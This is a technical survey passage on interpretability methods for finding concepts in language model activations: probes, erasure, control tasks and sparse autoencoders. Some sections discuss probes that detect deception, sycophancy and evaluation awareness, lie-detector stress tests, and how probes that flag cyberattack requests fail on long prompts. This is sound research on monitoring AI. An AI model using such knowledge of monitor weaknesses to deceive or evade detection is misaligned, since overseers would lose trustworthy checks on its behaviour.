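# Finding human concepts in language model activations: probes, supervised methods and sparse autoencoders, and where they fail

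## Concepts in activations, and what makes them entangled

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. To make the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information about the text, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, a review is favourable, or a passage concerns law. Engineers specify how the model learns during training but not what the numbers will represent, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards.

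Most work on finding concepts in activations uses one of three families of methods. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to predict a concept. Supervised subspace and slot methods use training to tie a chosen concept to a chosen part of the activation or a chosen unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that reconstructs each activation using only a few of its many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and the first use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to about 2024. All these methods work best on concepts that vary independently, but concepts in real text often vary together.

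### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A typical length is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

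Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector at any depth is a running sum:

activation after layer ℓ = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

This running sum is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and later layers use the surrounding words to add information about which meaning applies. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a passage of 100 tokens in a model with 30 layers yields 3,000 residual stream activations, each with thousands of numbers.

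A single number in such a vector seldom has a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that the model's computations with the residual stream don't single out individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space. A direction is a vector of length one. Most methods for finding concepts rely on the projection of an activation onto a direction, which measures how far the activation extends along it. The projection is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. For example, projecting the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

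### Linear representation and superposition

Two words need separating before the main hypothesis. A concept is a property that a person can name. A feature is a factor that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how features make up an activation:

x ≈ Wz

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers. The list z gives each feature's strength on this token, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Under the hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. In the strong version every concept is represented this way, and in the weak version only some are. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Probes and steering (changing activations along a direction to change the model's output) succeed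 for many concepts, which supports the weak version, but several known representations are not linear.

Superposition is when z has more entries than x, so the model stores more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but many more can fit if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another, because a feature that is present also adds a small component along the directions of others.

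A second problem is that different feature strengths can produce the same activation. Take three unit vectors in a plane, spaced evenly at 120 degrees. They sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation. To choose between them, a method has to add an assumption, usually that few features are active at once, which favors (1, 0, 0). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that, as a result, a model can encode concepts linearly even when no linear readout can recover them.

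Training can crowd features into shared space because rare, unrelated features seldom interfere in ways that are hard to correct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. When feature A is present and B is absent, the model must filter out a faint false signal for B, which a simple threshold can do. When both are present, the model must distinguish the combination from a stronger A alone, which is harder. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%.

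*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Researchers disagree about whether large language models work the same way. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. They point out that the usual evidence for it, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

### Five kinds of entanglement

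Concepts are entangled when a method cannot read or change them separately. The word covers at least five situations, with different causes and remedies.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "entangled" in its narrowest, geometric sense. Two features are entangled whenever their directions are not at right angles, because a change along one then shifts the projection on the other. If the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0.3, a push of 10 units along the first raises the projection on the second by 3. The classic example comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "doctor" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "nurse". The arithmetic should have changed only the gender, but it also changed the profession.

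Concepts can also occur together in text, as December and Christmas do. Passages collected to find the direction for Christmas will often mention December too, even if the model represents the two separately. Co-occurrence in the data can also lead a model to give concepts overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a text collection. When the compression was tight, or when training penalised large weights, words that occurred together received directions pointing partly the same way. This overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". But correlated features don't always overlap. In the experiments of *Toy Models of Superposition*, they took directions at right angles where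 there was room.

Nesting is stricter than co-occurrence. A passage about contract law is always about law, but many passages about law don't involve contracts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the relation formally: whenever the child feature is active, its parent is active too. More data can weaken the correlation between December and Christmas, since people can write about December without mentioning Christmas, but no amount of data will include a text about contract law that isn't about law. Fully independent control is therefore impossible for a nested pair, because a method can remove contracts and keep law but can't remove law and keep contract law. Nesting also causes a characteristic failure in sparse autoencoders. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024), the unit for the parent stopped responding whenever the child was present.

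Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found that the days of the week form a cycle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Wednesday and Thursday are neighbours on one curve and share its dimensions, so a method that looks for a separate direction for each day breaks a continuous curve into pieces.

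The last kind of entanglement arises in the layers after the one where researchers measure directions. These later layers process activations nonlinearly, so two concepts with well-separated directions can still affect each other's expression in the output. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the resulting texts on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Similarity cannot fully predict them because it is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the side effects can be opposite. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but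 steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The same intervention can have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single units of a sparse autoencoder from the activations of Gemma-2-2B across many prompts. Each removal changed the activations along one fixed direction, but the resulting changes in the model's predictions rarely followed a single direction. They varied most for units involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the right output depends on which word the prompt contains. Correcting for overlap cannot remove effects like these. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) attributes the interference that remains after such a correction to nonlinear interactions, shifts in attention and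 dimensions that the measured directions miss.

### Measuring interference

Overlap and co-occurrence matter most together, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that combines them. The measure applies to any method that rebuilds activations as a weighted sum of directions, such as a sparse autoencoder. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has a direction and, on each token, an activation value that is zero when the latent is inactive.

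Suppose two latents have values a and b on some token, and their directions have length one and overlap ρ. The squared length of their sum is a² + b² + 2abρ. The first two terms belong to the latents individually, and the third exists only because the directions overlap and both latents are active. Effective interference is the average of abρ over the data, and it splits into three factors:

I = ρ · π · M

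The overlap ρ is the cosine between the two directions. The co-activation frequency π is the share of tokens on which both latents are active. The conditional magnitude M is the average of the product ab on those tokens. When latent values are never negative, I has the same sign as ρ. Costa and Tolooshams call positive interference constructive and negative interference destructive.

If two latents have a sizeable overlap of 0.3 but are active together on only 1% of tokens, with a conditional magnitude of 4, their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.012. A second pair has an overlap of only 0.05, but its latents are active together on half of all tokens, with a conditional magnitude of 1, so their effective interference is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025. The second pair has about twice the interference with a sixth of the overlap, so a check of angles alone would flag the wrong pair. Two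 latents that are never active together have zero effective interference, however close their directions are.

Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model. During training, the overlap across all directions rose, but effective interference fell from its peak because training mainly pushed apart the directions of latents that were active together. In autoencoders that use separate weights for detecting a latent and for rebuilding the activation, constructive and destructive interference together still came to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction.

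All three factors are worth computing separately, because frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones can yield the same I. The measure describes the latents that a method has learned, which may not match the model's own features or anyone's concepts. Constructive interference is not necessarily good for the reconstruction, and the measure does not predict what happens in later layers. It also would not show the asymmetry between thoroughness and disclosed uncertainty, because I, like the angle, is the same in both directions.

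### Known or unknown concepts

The choice of method depends first on whether the concept is already known and labelled. If it is, the natural start is a supervised method, usually a linear probe. For finding concepts that nobody has listed, the usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes as "a set of linear probes without known labels". When someone can name a concept but has not yet labelled examples of it, a supervised method is generally still the better start, since collecting examples is often less work than training an autoencoder and searching through thousands of latents.

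With a supervised method, the person who picks the examples has to deal with the entanglement. They can include text about December that doesn't mention Christmas, and contrast contract law with other kinds of law instead of with cookery, but the labels will separate only what they thought to separate. A sparse autoencoder is trained on text with whatever co-occurrences it contains, so the person who interprets the latents has to deal with the entanglement afterwards. The latents also may not cover every concept the model represents, so the lack of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. But a latent may pick out a distinction that no one had thought to label or train a probe for.

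## Finding a known concept with labelled examples

To fit a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept and records the model's activations on them. The probe's score for an activation x is w · x + c, where w is a vector of weights and c is a constant. The vector w, rescaled to length one, is an estimate of the concept's direction.

Treating such weights as a concept's direction comes from research on images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. Earlier probes had predicted a network's own output classes (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025, *Probing the Probes*), but this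 method worked for any concept that someone could illustrate with examples.

Kim and colleagues used the vector to test whether a concept influenced a prediction. For each picture of a zebra, they calculated whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved slightly along the "striped" vector. The concept's TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would rise. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. A vector that passes this test can still respond to more than one concept, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that the score for the intended concept then includes the effect of the others.

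### Collecting the texts

A probe learns whatever separates the positive texts from the negative ones, so the negatives help define the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the example of "politician". If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, including the name of a party. If they are random words, it may respond to any person. A good set of negatives therefore includes both people who aren't politicians and political text that names no politician.

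Superficial cues also need to be balanced across the labels. Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) looked for a truth direction using statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They sampled countries for the false statements at the same frequencies as in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

Sometimes the text gives away the label. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) placed each of 306 true facts after an instruction describing the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and used activations only from the fact's remaining words. If they had included activations from the instruction, the probe could have just detected the word "deceptive". For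 another behaviour they left out formatting tokens, which were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens.

### Choosing a layer and a token

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a quick probe at each one and compare the probes on examples not used for fitting. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect throughout an image network, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. In the 32-layer language model that Bajwa and Poesio studied, the best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. The exact choice doesn't always matter much, since deception probes were nearly perfect at every layer from 11 to 20. The layer should be chosen without using the final test data, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a separate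 dataset for this. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead used every layer, fitting a probe to each and combining their scores with a second classifier.

In the models discussed here, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the evidence must come at or before the chosen token. To locate the information about truth, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same statement about Toronto. Some replacements at the end of the statement, including at its full stop, made the model more likely to answer "true". They chose the full stop for their probes because activations on the last word sometimes reflected mainly which word it was.

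In conversations, the tokens that mark the end of a turn can play a similar role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-27B, probes trained on these tokens predicted the model's preferences better than probes trained on an average over the task's text. Probes trained on neighbouring markers had nearly the same direction, so the choice of marker mattered little.

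### Pooling over tokens

If the evidence could be anywhere in a text, the scores of its n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, must be combined into one score.

| Pooling | Score of the text | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | the end of the text settles the matter | misses evidence that did not reach the end |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | evidence is spread through the text | dilutes a short passage |
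| Maximum | the largest score | a few tokens carry the evidence | false alarms in long texts |
| Attention | weighted average with learned weights | the position of the evidence varies | more parameters to fit |

Suppose one token in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0. The mean is only 0.1, while the maximum is 10. But the maximum also grows with the number of tokens. If scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 10 averages about 1.5 and the largest of 10,000 averages about 3.9.

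*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. Taking the maximum of a short moving average instead cut this to 2%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 14%.

We also have reason to expect strong evidence for a concept in only a few tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens inside labelled passages or image regions with tokens from examples without the concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of tokens inside the labelled regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues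 attribute this to attention. In a head aligned with the concept, a token that already scores high attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and adds their contribution to its own, so the gap between the highest-scoring tokens and the rest grows. They predict that the highest scores eventually even out, but only after more layers than real models usually have.

The maximum worked best, with F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70 on three text datasets, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for the mean and 0.21 to 0.45 for the last token. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) with recall (the share of texts containing the concept that the probe flags). Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded.

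The maximum isn't always the right choice, though. Bajwa and Poesio did not test it, but they found that the ranking of the other methods depended on where the evidence appeared in the text. In real conversations, where the stakes depend on the whole situation, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the last token 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For sycophancy the last token did best, because the sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in the final word.

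### Fitting the direction

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The simplest estimate of the direction is the difference in means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this for the way activations vary within each class:

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here S is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely within a class.

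Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c)), and chooses w and c to minimise

−sum of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The label y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression and discriminant analysis find the same direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

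With real data, the activations often have more dimensions than there are examples. S then has no inverse, and the standard fix is to add a constant to its diagonal. Logistic regression needs its penalty for a similar reason. If the training set is perfectly separable, the weights grow without limit without a penalty, and different optimisers can settle on different directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 100 images for each of 148 concepts, and every training set was perfectly separable.

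The difference in means needs no matrix inverse and no tuning. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, it classified about as well as logistic regression on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but worse on one with 7 billion. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments at 8 billion parameters, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes in new kinds of text, and the difference in means was best at detecting sycophancy. Fitting both takes little compute once the activations are saved. These results don't establish which method gives the better steering direction.

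A k-sparse probe is a logistic regression in which at most k entries of w are nonzero. It suits MLP neurons better than the residual stream, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, while the residual stream has no such special coordinates. There are too many sets of k neurons to try them all, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes shortcuts. One ranks neurons by the difference in their mean activation between the two classes and keeps the top k. Another fits a larger probe and repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights. With either method, the final probe is a new logistic regression fitted to the chosen neurons.

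A sparse probe's errors help to interpret the neurons it uses. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

### Testing on held-out text

Examples that share material should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Bajwa and Poesio kept both members of a pair together when comparing layers, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) grouped its trials by the passage they used. It is also useful to compare a probe with a simple rule. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or its special tokens.

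A second test should use a different kind of text. Three of the five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio fitted reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts, but none exceeded 0.71 on role-play conversations. Even a good result on the second test shows only that the activations predict the label. Control tasks and erasure help show whether the model represents the concept and uses it.

### Two correlated concepts, worked through

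Suppose that some texts are about law and some are formal in tone, and that the two properties often go together. Let a be 1 for a text about law and −1 otherwise, and let b be 1 for a formal text and −1 otherwise. Each value occurs equally often. The activation is

x = a·u + b·v + noise

The directions u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, so the model represents the two concepts separately. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. The aim is to recover u using labels only for a, when a and b have a correlation of 0.8.

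A correlation of 0.8 means that a and b agree in 90% of texts and disagree in 10%. Among texts about law, the average of b is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The class means are

μ₊ = u + 0.8v and μ₋ = −u − 0.8v

and their difference is 2u + 1.6v. The tangent of its angle to u is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, so the difference in means is 39 degrees off. More texts of the same kind will not help, since these are already the exact means.

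Discriminant analysis also needs the variation within each class. Among texts about law, a is fixed, so only the noise varies along u, with variance σ². Along v, b varies as well, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, for a total of 0.36 + σ². The inverse of S divides each component by its variance:

w = (2 / σ²)u + (1.6 / (0.36 + σ²))v

The tangent of the angle to u is now 0.8σ² / (0.36 + σ²). With a noise variance of 0.04, this is 0.032 / 0.40 = 0.08, an error of about 5 degrees. With a noise variance of 1, it is 0.8 / 1.36 = 0.59, an error of about 30 degrees.

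Discriminant analysis can correct the direction because law and formality disagree in 10% of texts, so activations vary along v even when a does not change. Strong noise hides this variation and also makes formality more useful as a second clue to whether a text is about law. The tilt then improves classification. The accuracies below are for a noise variance of 1 and a threshold of zero.

| Direction | Angle from u | Accuracy at correlation 0.8 | Accuracy at correlation 0 |
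|---|---|---|---|
| u itself | 0° | 84% | 84% |
| Discriminant analysis | 30° | 89% | 78% |
| Difference in means | 39° | 88% | 74% |

On held-out texts with the same correlation, both wrong directions would therefore score higher than the right one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similar problem in a real image network. They collected pictures that a probe had wrongly flagged as containing a concept, such as a horse, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its positive examples contained the concept. Across 148 concepts, these second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

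A strong penalty makes the tilt worse. The penalty adds a constant to every variance in S, which is a common way to stabilise the inverse. In the easy case, where the noise variance is 0.04, adding 0.96 raises the error from 5 degrees back to 30, as in the hard case.

Discriminant analysis isn't always closer to u than the difference in means is. If a and b are independent but their directions overlap with a cosine of 0.3, the difference in means is exactly 2u. With a noise variance of 0.04, discriminant analysis gives a direction tilted 17 degrees away from u, which cancels the interference from v. Marks and Tegmark describe the same weakness in logistic regression. The tilted direction is better than u for detecting a, even though the model represents a along u.

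At a correlation of 1, b always equals a, and the activation becomes

x = a(u + v) + noise

Only the sum u + v affects the data. If the law direction were v and the formality direction u, every activation would be the same, so a method that was right in one case would be wrong in the other. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, and add that even a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make separation possible in theory. In their experiments with generated sentences, probes on two small models got worse only once the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.5.

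### Correcting the data

A high cosine between the directions fitted for different concepts is one warning sign, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses this cosine to measure entanglement. In the worked example, the differences in means for law and formality have a cosine of 0.98, although the true directions are at right angles. Refitting on balanced texts can show whether the overlap comes from the texts or from the model, which can't be determined from the cosine alone.

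A balanced design has equal numbers of texts for all four combinations of law and formality. The average of b is then zero in both classes, and the difference in means is 2u. Balancing an existing collection can mean discarding most of it. Of 1,000 texts with a correlation of 0.8, 450 are formal texts about law, 450 are informal texts about other subjects, and each of the mixed combinations has only 50, so equal groups leave 200 texts. If the texts are also labelled for formality, the researcher can keep all 1,000 by computing the difference in means separately for formal and informal texts and averaging the two. Each difference is 2u, but its precision depends heavily on its group of 50.

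Matched pairs achieve this balance within each pair. If two texts differ in a and share b, subtracting their activations leaves 2u plus noise. In practice, the edit that creates a pair often changes more than the concept. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs differed only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. Most of their probes scored above 0.95 on new scenarios where only the instruction differed, but none scored above 0.71 when the answer itself differed. The probes may have detected the instruction more than the deception.

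Another remedy is to add examples that reverse the correlation between the target concept and the confounding one. True statements about cities are usually more probable than false ones, but adding "not" reverses this. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet "France" is the most likely ending. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both plain and negated statements generalised better than probes trained only on plain ones.

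*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing linear probes for truth or deception, which differed mainly in their training data. It used three test sets in which true answers were improbable, contradicted the beliefs of the character the model was playing, or broke an instruction. In the third set, the model was told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets. Every probe failed at least one test. A simple linear probe trained on both elementary facts and answers that conflicted with instructions passed all three.

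For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues replaced the random negatives with examples of the alternatives, training "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed". The resulting vector describes only what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. The same approach helps with nested concepts such as law and contract law. A text can't be about contract law without being about law, so only three of the four combinations exist. If the contributions add up as in the worked example, those three groups are enough to find both directions. Comparing texts on other areas of law with texts on other subjects gives the direction for law, and comparing texts on contract law with texts on other areas of law gives the direction for contracts.

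## Checking what a probe has picked up

As the example of law and formality showed, a probe can score well on held-out text while relying partly on a correlated concept. It may also have memorised which words go with which label. Even a perfect score can't show whether later layers use the information the probe finds. No single check covers all of these problems.

### Control tasks

The standard test for memorisation comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using a corpus with 45 tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received one random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. "Dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A language model has no reason to represent such tags,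 so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
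| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

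The random labels should follow whatever pattern the probe might be using. If every passage gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out passages, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Giving one random label to all passages that share a template, source or position is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

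Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, which rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The activations may already contain the information needed for the control task, so a high control score doesn't always reflect what the probe itself has learned. An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

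Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but it can't show which of two correlated properties they encode. A probe for law that partly detects formality still has high selectivity, because random labels are correlated with neither law nor formality.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can remove it from the activations and see what happens to the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed the concept by iterative nullspace projection:

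1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the classifier's weights. For two classes and a weight vector w of length one, x becomes x − (w · x)w.
3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.

Any damage to the activations may make the model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

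| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

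Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt the model. For example, a probe detects the start of a phrase far better than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, yet removing this information does no harm. The evidence that the model uses a property is clearest for part of speech. For grammatical relations, removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model, so the extra loss of five points is weak evidence that the model uses them. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy for coarse part of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 74%, so the procedure had also removed other information.

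If removing a concept has no effect, that result holds only for the layer and output tested. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The figures above also come from inputs in which the model could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions.

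### Exact linear erasure

Nullspace projection needs many rounds because it removes the direction of the classifier's weights, which is usually not the direction in which the class means differ. The means still differ a little after the projection, and the next classifier uses that difference. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) adds that the weights tend to include features correlated with the concept even when the probe predicts the right concept, so each round can also remove those features.

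*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss such as the logistic loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. If the means coincide, the average score is therefore the same for every class, and replacing all scores by that average can't increase the loss.

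For two classes, let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference in means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations. A linear map erases the concept exactly when it sends δ to zero. Many maps do, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average:

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how strongly the concept is present, using the same direction as discriminant analysis. The formula then subtracts that amount along the difference in means, δ. Mean projection, a simpler method, removes the ordinary projection onto δ, which is also exact but changes the activations more.

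For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the tags partly detectable. The largest effect was at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with nullspace projection, so the choice of method also changed where BERT appeared to use part of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated Elazar and colleagues' controls on three tasks. In two of them, removing random directions hurt the model more than nullspace projection did, which never happened with mean projection or LEACE. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less compute.

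The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If half the positive examples lie at −1 and half at 1, and the negative ones all lie at 0, both classes have mean zero, but the absolute value separates them perfectly. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the class means differ slightly, and this difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples.

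Later layers can also rebuild an erased concept from the remaining information. *LEACE* therefore describes erasing a concept at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Erasing part of speech in this way from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. A rival method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods erase the tags exactly, so much of the difference probably comes from damage to other information. Even the smaller increase may include some of this damage, so it is an uncertain estimate of how much the model relies on part of speech.

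Whether a model seems to use what a probe detects also depends on which output is measured. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which sparse units in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the units that contributed only to the probe's score cut its average from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. The score stayed almost the same when they removed the units that contributed only to the next token, though the token changed every time. Removing the units that contributed to both lowered the score as much as removing the probe-only units did, and changed the token in 38% of cases, so the model's detection of toxicity isn't wholly separate from its output.

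Another approach is to measure how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes along the probe's directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked this sensitivity at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. For part of speech, it peaked early and then fell, while the probe's selectivity rose and levelled off. So a concept can stay easy to decode after the loss has become less sensitive to it.

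### What erasure does to a correlated concept

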